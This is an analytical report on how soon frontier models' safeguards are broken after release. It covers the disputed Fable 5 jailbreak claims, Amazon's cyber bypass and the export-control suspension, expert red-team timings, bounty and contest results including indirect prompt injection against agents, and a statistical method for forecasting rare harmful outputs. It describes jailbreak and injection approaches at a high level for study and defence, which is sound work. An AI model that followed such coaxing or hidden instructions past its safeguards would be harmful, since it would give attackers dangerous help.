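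These tests mostly covered serious breaks in cybersecurity. They gave a forecaster little reason to expect that the first week would pass without someone posting a minor break, and Anthropic did not predict that it would.

### Pliny's claim

Pliny announced on X that he had "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, he claimed to have gotten useful information from the model on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. He posted several screenshots and what he said was the model's system prompt, though leaking a system prompt does not count as a jailbreak.

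Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, stated as fact that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days", but did not specify which bypass he meant. A reader's comment under his post links to Pliny's announcement on X. Each X post's ID number encodes the time of posting, which for this one was 2:26 pm Eastern time on 10 June. Anthropic's launch post gives a date but no hour. Pliny took more than 24 hours if the model came out before 2:26 pm on 9 June, and less if it came out later.

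Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Pliny's post did not demonstrate a jailbreak. It counts something as a jailbreak only if it gets past the core safeguards and gives meaningful help with something like bioweapons or a sophisticated cyberattack. It said Pliny had persuaded the model to continue after it refused in conversation, which is possible with nearly all language models, but the separate classifiers had stayed in place. Anthropic also said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It reviewed recent usage more widely and found no sign that anyone had got dangerous content past the safeguards.

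The point about which model wrote the outputs may be the most damaging to Pliny's claim. Opus 4.8 handles flagged requests, so a user can get a reply from a weaker model during a Fable 5 session. SecurityWeek does not report which model produced the disputed outputs, so this is only one possible explanation. Outsiders can't check it from screenshots, but Anthropic has the logs.

Anthropic's definition is harder to accept. Refusal training is one of the safeguards, so coaxing a model past its refusals is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, even if the result is harmless. By 30 June Anthropic had softened its language, calling the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far "minor", which is a kind of jailbreak in its own classification, though it did not name Pliny. His post meets the weaker definition, which requires only a public demonstration, if at least one of his genuine outputs was something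 Fable 5 refuses when asked plainly. Anthropic's account of the coaxing suggests that at least one was.

### Amazon's report and the export controls

The government's intervention began on the night of Thursday 11 June, when Amazon called administration officials to share a report on how it had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason not to harm the launch. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. An Amazon spokesperson said that governments often ask for the company's advice on security risks and that it does not disclose those discussions.

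Officials tried for hours early on Friday to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but failed. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called again at 1 pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details.

The formal order arrived at 5:21 pm. A US official confirmed in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that it came from the Commerce Department. The order barred all foreign nationals, including those working at Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

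*15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”* (Willison, 2026) includes the log of a script that sent Fable 5 a message about once a minute that evening. The model last answered at 9:57 pm Eastern time, and the next request failed at 9:59 pm. By then, the public had been able to attack Fable 5 for a little over three days.

The government's reasons are known mainly through unnamed officials. Axios's sources said that Amazon had reached parts of the Mythos model that pose a national security threat. One official said that the administration did not see other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking also complained about Anthropic's attitude, saying that "this would have never happened" if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

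Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and objected that this did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt all new releases by leading developers. It did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a transparent process set out in law.

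### How serious was Amazon's bypass?

According to Anthropic, the report describes how Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the report to Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, who says Anthropic was not paying her. Willison quotes her as saying that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with planted flaws. By her account, Fable 5 refused their first request and then helped with ordinary defensive work, and the researchers took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test whether a repair has worked.

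Moussouris concluded that there had been no bypass. She argued that defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and that a model that could not help with this would be worse at fixing bugs. She told Axios that the government had greatly overreacted to the report's contents.

Anthropic also tried the same tasks on other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller and older models. That would mean a rating of CJS-0 on Anthropic's severity scale.

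The comparison is good evidence about the reported flaws but weaker evidence about the technique. Amazon's researchers tried the technique on flaws that were already known or that they had planted, and Anthropic describes the ones it saw as relatively simple. Weaker models can find simple flaws, so a test on simple flaws cannot show whether the technique would also unlock the abilities that only Mythos 5 has. That possibility is the best argument for the government's caution. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no such abilities but does not describe a trial on harder code.

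The exploit code is also hard to judge. Anthropic wants its classifiers to block exploit development, so if Fable 5 wrote a working exploit, the safeguards failed to block something they should have, even if the exploit was useless to an attacker. But Moussouris describes the researchers assembling the test scripts by hand from ordinary repairs, in which case there was much less to block. Anthropic calls the behaviour a borderline case, which seems fair.

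### The return on 1 July

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then, the company had reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

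The 99% figure applies to the technique as Amazon described it, and a reworded version might do better. Shen and colleagues' 2023 experiments with ChatGPT prompts showed how much a small change in wording can help. Retrying also helps: if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic's claim that the leaked answers are too vague to be useful therefore matters as much as the 99% figure.

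The strongest endorsement of the safeguards is second-hand. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) attributes the remark to Anthropic and cites no CAISI report. If the remark is accurate, experts in the department that ordered the suspension thought highly of the safeguards it had judged inadequate. The two views are compatible, since safeguards can stop nearly everything and still have one gap that worries officials.

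Politics probably affected the timing too. Willison quotes a mid-June Axios report in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that Anthropic might get its models back by changing its attitude, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". A forecaster predicting when a jailbreak will trigger government action therefore also has to predict Washington politics.

Social media posts claimed that someone broke the model again in early July and that Anthropic withdrew it a second time. Neither claim has been confirmed, and the second withdrawal almost certainly did not happen. On 9 August, Willison (2026) reproduced a notice that Anthropic had written to tell Claude about the events, which lists only one suspension, from 12 June to 1 July.

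### The eleven jailbreaks that 0DIN already had

0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks and other flaws in AI systems, says it broke Fable 5 before most attackers had started. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, explains that the company runs its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks against each new model as soon as it ships. Eleven worked on Fable 5 on the first day, within hours of release. The same catalogue had produced 91 working jailbreaks against Opus 4.8 and 130 against Opus 4.7. Hall calls eleven a minimum because the suspension cut the testing short.

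0DIN sells AI security testing, and Hall's post advertises its scanner, so the company benefits if readers believe that every model has undiscovered holes. He does credit Anthropic with a large improvement, which a pure sales pitch might have left out. The bigger problem is that Hall does not describe what the eleven jailbreaks unlocked, how reliably they worked or how many jailbreaks the catalogue contains. He also does not explain how 0DIN made sure that Fable 5 had written the answers. 91 of 0DIN's jailbreaks worked on Opus 4.8, the fallback model, so its replies could account for some of the eleven.

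Hall also blames Pliny's post for the export controls. He is probably wrong, because Axios and Anthropic both trace the order to Amazon's report, and Axios had sources on both sides.

Even so, his account shows that private discovery can come before public disclosure. 0DIN says it had working jailbreaks on 9 June, a day before Pliny's post. It announced them on 16 June without disclosing the techniques. The jailbreaks were older than the model, so nobody had to invent anything in those first hours. For minor breaks, the delay after a launch may mostly be the time people take to try jailbreaks they already have and decide to post them.

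Hall's counts also give a rough estimate for the next model. If all eleven jailbreaks were among the 91 that had worked on Opus 4.8, about 12% still worked after the change of model. If each of the eleven also has an independent 12% chance of working after another such improvement, the probability that at least one works on the next launch day is about 76%. Related jailbreaks tend to fail together, which would lower that figure, while new additions to the catalogue would raise it.

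### The dates under each definition

| What counts as the first jailbreak | Date | Time since release | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A break by an official tester with early access | 9 June, announced with the model | None | The public had no access when it happened |
| A private break by a company | 9 June | Hours | 0DIN published no evidence |
| A public claim with screenshots | 10 June | About a day | Anthropic disputes it |
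| A bypass that moved a government | 12 June | About three days | Depends on politics as well as on the model |
| A public description of Amazon's method | By 16 June | About a week | Nobody could use the model by then |
| A universal jailbreak | None by 30 June | More than three days of public access | Relies on Anthropic's word |

The date for Amazon's bypass is especially hard to pin down. The researchers had found it by 11 June at the latest, the government acted on it on 12 June, and Moussouris had described the method in public by 16 June. Fable 5 was offline by then and came back with the new classifier, so ordinary users who read her description could never try the method on the original safeguards.

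Three weeks without a universal jailbreak is weak evidence that the safeguards were strong, because the public had no access to the model for most of that time. Attackers had much longer after the model returned, and there is still no well-sourced report that anyone found one. FAR.AI did not break Fable 5 when it compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol and others. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), an automated study, scored attacks on individual harmful requests, so it did not test for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic expects people to find universal jailbreaks eventually but did not estimate when.

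The definition of a break also changes the estimates from the record of launches, which treated Fable 5 as censored after three days. If Pliny's claim counts as a break, the estimated share of models broken within a week rises from 63% to 70%. The share broken within 24 hours also rises, from 50% to 60%, but only if Anthropic released the model after 2:26 pm on 9 June. Fable 5 remains censored for the stricter cybersecurity question, which requires a published technique rated CJS-1 or higher. No independent tester has confirmed Pliny's claim, and Amazon's method is not severe enough to qualify if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right.

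## Timed expert tests, bounties and public contests

Nobody recorded how many people attacked Claude Fable 5 in its first three days, or how long they spent. Organised tests provide this kind of data, because the testers start at a known time and work towards a fixed goal, and the organisers count failures as well as successes. But most results are given in hours worked or number of attempts, while a forecast of the first public jailbreak needs calendar hours.

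### How long the UK institute's experts take

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of research on more than 30 AI systems. To test safeguards, the institute's experts pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak. They consider the search finished when the model complies at a high rate with requests it was trained to refuse. Its answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. The experts have found a universal jailbreak in every system they have tested.

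The best-known result compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to break the later system's. The UK government described this as a rise "between model generations", but the institute does not name the systems, and they may come from different developers.

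The two times also cover different kinds of work. The seven hours were spent developing a new attack, while the 10 minutes were spent finding and applying one that was already public. The shorter time therefore excludes the time the inventor spent developing the public attack. If that took an hour, including it would reduce the ratio from 40 to about six. For a launch-day forecast, though, 10 minutes is the right figure for the earlier system, because the public also starts with attacks that already exist.

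Xander Davies, who works on these tests at the institute, gave more timings in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025). The table combines them with the report's comparison.

| Comparison | Easier target | Harder target | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems, six months apart (biological misuse) | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
| Two kinds of request to the same model | Other harms: 10 minutes | Biological misuse: about 5 hours | About 30 |
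| Recent models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours | About 10 |
| Open-weight and closed models | Open-weight | Closed | About 15 |

Davies calls attack time "a pretty rough metric", so the ratios are approximate. Still, which request the attacker chose mattered nearly as much as which system they attacked. Developers have put their strongest defences around biological weapons, and an attacker who will accept any harmful output can avoid those defences. Davies thinks this is why a model can look robust in its system card while people on Twitter quickly post toxic output from it. This explanation also fits the record of launches, where low-severity breaks appeared within hours and serious ones were rare.

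The ratio for open-weight models depends on which closed models they are compared with. The institute found that open-weight models took much less time to break than well-defended closed models, but about the same time as closed models with weaker defences. A forecaster who knows only that a model is closed therefore knows little about how long its safeguards will last.

A model's general ability doesn't help much in predicting its resistance to attacks either. More capable models might be expected to resist better because they understand more of what an attacker is doing. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public contest that it ran with the security company Gray Swan. The R² was 0.097, meaning that a straight-line relationship with GPQA scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in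 resistance. More capable models did slightly better, but if the comparison covered the 19 models that the organisers later tested with those attacks, chance alone would produce a link at least this strong about one time in five.

This comparison used attack success rates, so it does not directly show how a model's capability affects the hours experts need to break its safeguards. It also leaves out the attacker's capability, which matters for some scaling laws. The institute attributes the differences in resistance mostly to how much effort developers put into their defences. A forecaster would therefore learn more from which domains a developer has defended, and how heavily, than from the new model's benchmark scores.

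### What the expert clock leaves out

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the UK institute developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work before the model's release in April 2026. The jailbreak elicited forbidden content on every malicious cyber query in the test, including in multi-step tasks where the model used tools.

The testers had help that ordinary users would not get. OpenAI supplied the queries, so they didn't have to work out which requests would count. To measure what GPT-5.5 could do, the institute also had a version that refused fewer cyber requests. Such a version could also show a tester what a full answer looks like.

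OpenAI made several changes to the safeguards after seeing the jailbreak, so the public faced a different version. A configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its other external testing campaigns. The launch version could therefore take longer to break than the six hours the earlier one took.

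The six hours are also working time, so one expert could finish in a day, while a team with meetings and other projects could take a fortnight. The count excludes the years the experts spent learning their trade. The institute expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop an attack like the one on its better-defended system.

Timings for later models are less exact. The GPT-5.6 system card, as Penligent summarises it, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave a refusal rate of 91.5% on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests that got through fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%, but an attacker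 would not necessarily need five times as long, because attackers drop the techniques that fail and concentrate on whatever still works.

These results do not show the 40-fold rise continuing. The time experts needed to break safeguards rose from minutes to hours by 2025 and was still in hours in 2026. The comparison is rough because the 2025 figures are for biology and the 2026 figures are for cybersecurity, where blanket refusals would also block defenders' legitimate work.

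### Anthropic's bounty and public demonstration

Anthropic has run longer tests, with many more people, of Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of safety classifiers that check a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic writes a list of principles, the "constitution", that sets out which content is allowed. Claude uses the list to generate many example requests and answers, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them.

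Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a bug bounty for a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants got a list of ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, and could use any technique. To win up to $15,000, they had to find a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none succeeded.

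A test like this needs a rule for what counts as an answer. The paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) includes grading instructions based on a prepared list of topics for each question. To count, an answer has to cover a minimum number of those topics in the right context. Most launch-day claims are held to a looser standard, and a screenshot of a few alarming sentences is often enough.

The prototype was impractical to deploy because it refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run. Anthropic built an updated version and tested it on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts, of which 86% worked without classifiers and 4.4% worked with them. The new version refused 0.38% more harmless requests, a difference small enough to be chance, and added 23.7% to computing costs.

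Anthropic opened the updated system to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. Participants had to pass eight levels in order, each with one question about chemical weapons. Anthropic offered no prize until 5 February, when it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak.

The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats with the system and spent about 3,700 hours on it between them. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four did so on the sixth and seventh days:

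- One used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak.
- One used a jailbreak that Anthropic called borderline, because it needed substantial changes for some questions and parts of the answer to the last one.
- Two got detailed answers to every question, but with methods too specific to count as universal.

Anthropic paid all four, for a total of $55,000.

The bounty and the demonstration produced too few universal jailbreaks to show whether their underlying rates differ. When an event has not occurred in 3,000 hours, a standard rule of thumb puts the 95% upper limit on its rate at three per 3,000 hours, or one per 1,000. One universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours is compatible with any rate from about one per 660 hours to one per 146,000, so the two ranges overlap almost entirely. By the same rule, the 1,000 hours of bounty testing on Fable 5 that produced no universal jailbreak rule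 out only rates above about one per 330 hours.

Willison objected to the original bounty's goal. He thought a jailbreak for only some of the ten questions would still have revealed a worrying gap, yet the headline result did not count it. The demonstration's results support him. Anthropic's chart shows that all 339 participants passed the first question, so partial successes were common, and someone posting a jailbreak on launch day needs only one answer. The count probably leaves out people who tried and never passed a level. Anthropic does not give the time of the first partial success, but it must have come well before the first full pass, since hundreds of people got at least one answer and only four got all eight.

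### Why the demonstration resembles a launch

The February demonstration is the closest thing so far to a controlled version of a launch. Everyone got access at the same moment, so the start time is clear. Anthropic fixed the questions in advance and left the classifiers unchanged all week. It counted everyone's chats, including those of people who made no progress, and had committed to announcing the result either way. Records of real launches lack nearly all of these features, as do most developers' figures for red-teaming before release. For example, OpenAI reported 5,000 hours of red-teaming for GPT-5 but didn't say when the testers first succeeded.

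The first full pass came after a little over five days. If people worked at a steady pace through the week, they had spent about 2,600 hours by then, but the pace was probably not steady because the prize money arrived on the third day. If nobody had passed by 10 February, a forecaster could still have used the result as a censored observation of seven days.

Anthropic names two ways in which the demonstration was easier than a real attack. Participants could learn at once from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out, which is slow and difficult. Anthropic also did not try to respond during the week, though in normal operation it could watch for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and update the classifiers when someone found a weakness.

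The grader matters less for the date of a first public jailbreak than Anthropic suggests, because someone who wants to post a screenshot needs only an answer that looks convincing, even if the chemistry doesn't work. The frozen classifiers matter more, at least for a break that takes days to develop. They make little difference to one that takes an hour, because the developer has had no time to react.

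The grader also made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that a corrected rerun would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions, and most of the people affected had submitted again. Errors of this size hardly change a success rate, but they can matter more for the time to a first success, which depends on a single submission, so Anthropic regraded the attempts of the two participants who had stopped one level short.

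### A month of attacks on AI agents

The contest behind the R² figure was much larger and tested AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a database to carry out tasks. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, nearly 2,000 people tried to make agents break their own rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records or deleting a user's calendar. The contest covered 22 models and 44 target behaviours, which the organisers introduced in four weekly waves. The UK institute sponsored the contest and judged disputed entries, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also contributed to the $171,800 prize pool.

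Gray Swan's (2025) totals for each model add up to 62,137 successful breaks in 1,797,957 chats, an average success rate of 3.46%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode had the lowest rate, at 1.47%, and Llama 3.3 70B had the highest, at 6.49%. GPT-4.5 is about ten times the size of GPT-4o, but its rate was slightly higher (2.58% against 2.41%).

The later paper on the contest, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), gives a higher average success rate of 12.7%. It reports 5.7% for direct attacks, in which the user types the malicious instructions, and 27.1% for indirect attacks, in which the attacker hides them in material the agent reads, such as a web page. Since even the direct rate is above 3.46%, the paper must use a different method of counting or averaging, perhaps calculating a rate for each behaviour before combining the rates. Total breaks divided by total chats is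 the more transparent measure of the chance that a typical attempt succeeds.

The average success rate of 3.46% per attempt mixes beginners with experts and easy targets with hard ones. It also includes attempts by people reusing working attacks they had already found. If every attempt instead had an independent 3.46% chance, an attacker would have even odds of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

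The organisers must have recorded the time of each first break, because they gave prizes for speed and for being first to break a particular model in a particular way. The paper does not report those times, or the number of attempts before each first break. It reports that most agents broke their rules on nearly all behaviours within 10 to 100 queries, but that figure comes from a second experiment, in which the researchers selected 4,700 attacks that had already worked in the contest and replayed them on 19 models. In that experiment, a single query was enough for 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model.

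The replay therefore measures how quickly proven attacks break a new model. It is a good guide to what happens on launch day, when attackers already have their own collection of attacks, as 0DIN did for Fable 5, but it tells us little about how much effort it takes to invent a jailbreak. The old attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, the two of the 19 models that had not been in the contest.

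OpenAI's o3 was added to the contest late, and the researchers suspect that this inflated the measured 2.50% success rate of attacks against it, presumably because participants had already practised on other models. A model can therefore seem weaker partly because its attackers have more experience by the time it is added.

Another limit is that the breaks varied in severity. Some forbidden behaviours would be serious in real life, but others were as mild as answering in a language that the agent's instructions ruled out. There were also false positives. In one case, the automated judge wrongly counted an answer as forbidden French after a participant had the agent repeat the word "week-end" 100 times. A few errors like this would barely affect an average over 1.8 million chats, but a single one can determine the time to a first break, because that time depends only on the earliest accepted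 entry.

A more recent contest had a similar average success rate. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in 272,000 attempts by 464 participants, or 3.2%. Rates for the 13 models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers had to hide instructions in outside material, get the agent to act on them and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. This was harder than the earlier task, so the similar averages don't show that safeguards stayed the same over the year. The lowest rate was about a third of the lowest in 2025, while the highest was above the highest in 2025, which fits the UK institute's finding that progress has been uneven.

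### From working hours to calendar hours

A task that takes one expert seven hours can be over much sooner when many people try it at once. Suppose that finding a jailbreak is a matter of luck, so that every hour of skilled work has the same chance of success and the average search takes seven hours. If n people each work for h hours, and none of them repeats another's work, the probability that at least one succeeds is:

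P = 1 − e^(−nh/7)

One person who works for an hour on launch evening has a 13% chance of breaking the model's safeguards. Working an hour each evening, that person would need a week on average. Twenty such people working during the same hour put in 20 hours of work, and there is a 94% chance that at least one of them succeeds within that hour.

The assumption that nobody repeats anyone else's work is the weak point, because attackers read the same forums and try the same ideas. If the twenty people form four groups of five, and everyone in a group tries the same thing, they count as only four independent searchers, and the probability drops from 94% to 44%.

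The agent contest had a lot of this duplication. With 22 models and 44 behaviours, there were at most 968 combinations to break, so the 62,137 successes averaged at least 64 per combination, and fewer than 2% of them can have been the first for their combination. The top five participants tied at 924 unique breaks each, which suggests that this was the maximum and that all five had broken the same combinations. A contest encourages such repetition by paying several people for the same break. At a launch, people have less reason to repeat a jailbreak once someone has posted it, but until then they don't know what others have tried.

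Most members of the public are also slower than the institute's experts. If they take ten times as long, the average search is 70 hours and the twenty people have only a 25% chance. Two hundred people would raise the chance back to 94%, or to 44% if they too worked in groups of five on the same ideas. A popular model can easily attract that many people, so lower skill delays the break only if there are few attackers or the skill gap is very large.

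The February demonstration suggests that experts can be far more productive per hour than the crowd. At the rate of the expert who took seven hours, the crowd's 3,700 hours of work would have produced about 530 universal jailbreaks, but they produced one. The comparison is unfair in several ways, since the systems were different and nobody had much reason to look for a second jailbreak after winning a prize. Even so, a forecaster who used expert hours in the formula without adjustment would have expected the demonstration to end within minutes of opening, and it lasted five days.

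The formula also fails if the work must be done in sequence. An attacker may need to learn how one safeguard responds before designing a way past the next, and twenty people could not then do seven hours of work in one hour. The earliest break would come seven hours after the first capable person starts. That could still be on launch day, but only if such a person is free and works without stopping.

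Tests cannot show whether an expert who could break a model's safeguards is available to try, because the organisers choose or pay the testers. The pool of experts is small, and the same groups recur. The UK institute tested prototypes of Anthropic's classifiers, then OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank the institute, CAISI and FAR.AI for testing the successor to those classifiers. Results from so few teams partly reflect what those teams are good at. The results are also not independent, since an expert who breaks one system brings that experience to the next.

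Bounty hunters also have different incentives from people who test a model after its public launch. Under an all-or-nothing rule, a bounty hunter earns nothing for a partial break and reports a full one privately to the developer. At launch, someone can get attention by immediately posting a trivial break, while a person who finds a serious one may keep it quiet or sell it. Forecasts based on test times will therefore tend to predict public reports of minor breaks too late and serious ones too early.

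Automated search has since reduced the human effort needed to break a model's safeguards. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

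## Forecasting the worst query from failed ones

When software writes the attacks, testers can count queries instead of hours. Before a launch, a developer might generate 1,000 attack prompts, send each to the model once and find that all of them fail. The public will send far more, so the developer needs to know how well the best of the next 100,000 prompts will work.

Counting failures sets only a loose upper limit on the success rate. By the rule of thumb used above for the bounties, 1,000 failures in a row put the rate below about three in 1,000, which still allows up to about 300 successes in 100,000 attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) got more information from the same kind of test by measuring how close each query came to working. Most of the researchers were at Anthropic, and they tested the company's own models.

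### From failed queries to a forecast

The method starts from each query's elicitation probability, p, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. One failed query might have p = 0.001 and another p = 0.0000001. A pass-or-fail test treats the two alike, although the first is far closer to working. The forecast takes five steps:

1. Collect a set of m evaluation queries of the kind that users will send after release.
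2. Estimate p for each query.
3. Convert each p into an elicitation score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. Riskier queries get higher scores.
4. Take the ten highest scores. Pair each with the logarithm of its survival probability S, the share of queries that score higher, and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b. The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach the higher scores.
5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release, n, and convert the resulting score back into a probability.

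The double logarithm keeps the forecast probability below 1, whereas a straight line drawn through the raw probabilities would eventually exceed it. The score has no upper or lower limit, and any score the line reaches converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. For example, the score is −1.93 for p = 0.001, 0.37 for p = 0.5 and 4.6 for p = 0.99.

The formula for step 5 follows from the line. Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds, so that the survival probability at Q(n) is 1/n. Then:

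log(1/n) = aQ(n) + b

Since log(1/n) = −log n, this rearranges to:

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The forecast probability is e^(−e^(−Q(n))). Jones and colleagues print the formula for Q(n) with log n − b instead of log n + b, which contradicts the line before it. Using the minus sign would change the forecast in the worked example below from 0.6% to 98%. It is almost certainly a misprint, because forecasts that far off could not have produced the accuracy that Jones and colleagues report. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), which tested the method independently, uses the plus sign.

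### Why the tail might be a straight line

Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample and how they grow with sample size. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, is roughly a central limit theorem for maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample, suitably rescaled, follows one of three families of distribution. The Fréchet family covers heavy tails, where a new record can far exceed the old one. The Weibull family covers quantities with a hard upper limit, and the Gumbel family covers many distributions whose tails thin out quickly.

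A Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β has a survival probability of 1 − e^(−ε), where ε = e^(−(x−μ)/β). Far out in the tail ε is tiny, and 1 − e^(−ε) is then almost equal to ε. Taking logarithms gives:

log S ≈ −x/β + μ/β

This is the straight line of step 4, with a = −1/β and b = μ/β.

The theorem does not prove that elicitation scores belong to the Gumbel family. Jones and colleagues argue that they do by analogy with the scaling laws of AI training, in which the logarithm of a model's prediction error falls roughly linearly as the logarithm of computing power rises. Drawing more queries and keeping the best is also a form of optimisation, and −log p is the same kind of error measure, so it might follow the same pattern. They offer this as intuition, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

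A distribution in the Gumbel family would not necessarily produce a straight line at realistic sample sizes either. The maxima of a normal distribution converge to a Gumbel, but Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the normal distribution's tail still bends on this plot. A line fitted to ten points can miss a bend that makes the forecast wrong a hundred times further out.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The tenth riskiest, which marks the top 1 in 100, has p = 0.0001, and the riskiest, which marks the top 1 in 1,000, has p = 0.001. To keep the arithmetic short, we can draw the line through these two points instead of fitting all ten.

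−log p is 9.21 for the first query and 6.91 for the second, so it shrinks by a quarter when the number of queries rises tenfold. A straight line adds the same amount to the score with every tenfold increase, so −log p keeps shrinking by a quarter. At 10,000 queries it is 5.18, and the worst query has p = e^(−5.18), or about 0.0056. At 100,000 queries it is 3.89, and p is about 0.021. The first tenfold increase multiplied p by ten, but the next two multiply it by only 5.6 and 3.7.

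The result depends heavily on the single riskiest query in the test. If the developer had drawn one with p = 0.002 instead of 0.001, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.059. With p = 0.0005 it would be 0.0056, so a fourfold difference in one observation changes the forecast tenfold. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it, and Jones and colleagues name this sensitivity as a weakness of the method.

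### One harmful answer or a reliable prompt

Jones and colleagues use the extended line to forecast three measures of risk:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0.5.
- Aggregate risk is the probability that at least one of the n queries, each answered once, produces the behaviour. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

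Aggregate risk is the chance that someone gets at least one harmful answer, which is enough for a screenshot. Worst-query risk is more relevant to whether someone finds a reliable prompt, because it measures how often the best prompt works when people reuse it. Behaviour frequency shows how many queries an attacker should expect to try. If one query in a million passes the threshold, an attacker who draws queries at random needs about a million on average to find one.

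The measures can differ greatly on the same line. The table continues the worked example. Its figures for aggregate risk are slightly low because they include only the riskiest 1% of queries.

| Queries | Worst-query risk | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.0056 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 0.021 | 42% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.054 | Over 99% |

At 100,000 queries, there is a 42% chance that at least one gets a harmful answer, although the best prompt works only about one time in 50. Only about one query in 100 billion works more than half the time. The cybersecurity question proposed in the first section requires a tester to reproduce a jailbreak at least once in ten attempts. A prompt with p = 0.1 would pass that test about 65% of the time, and on this line only one query in 6.6 million has a p that high. A forecaster who used aggregate risk to answer that question would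 expect a qualifying jailbreak far too early.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, Jones and colleagues chose 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusal training wrote 100,000 queries about each, intended to get another model to give harmful information. The researchers discarded queries that already contained a key word of the answer, since a real attacker would not have it. They tried the rest on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them.

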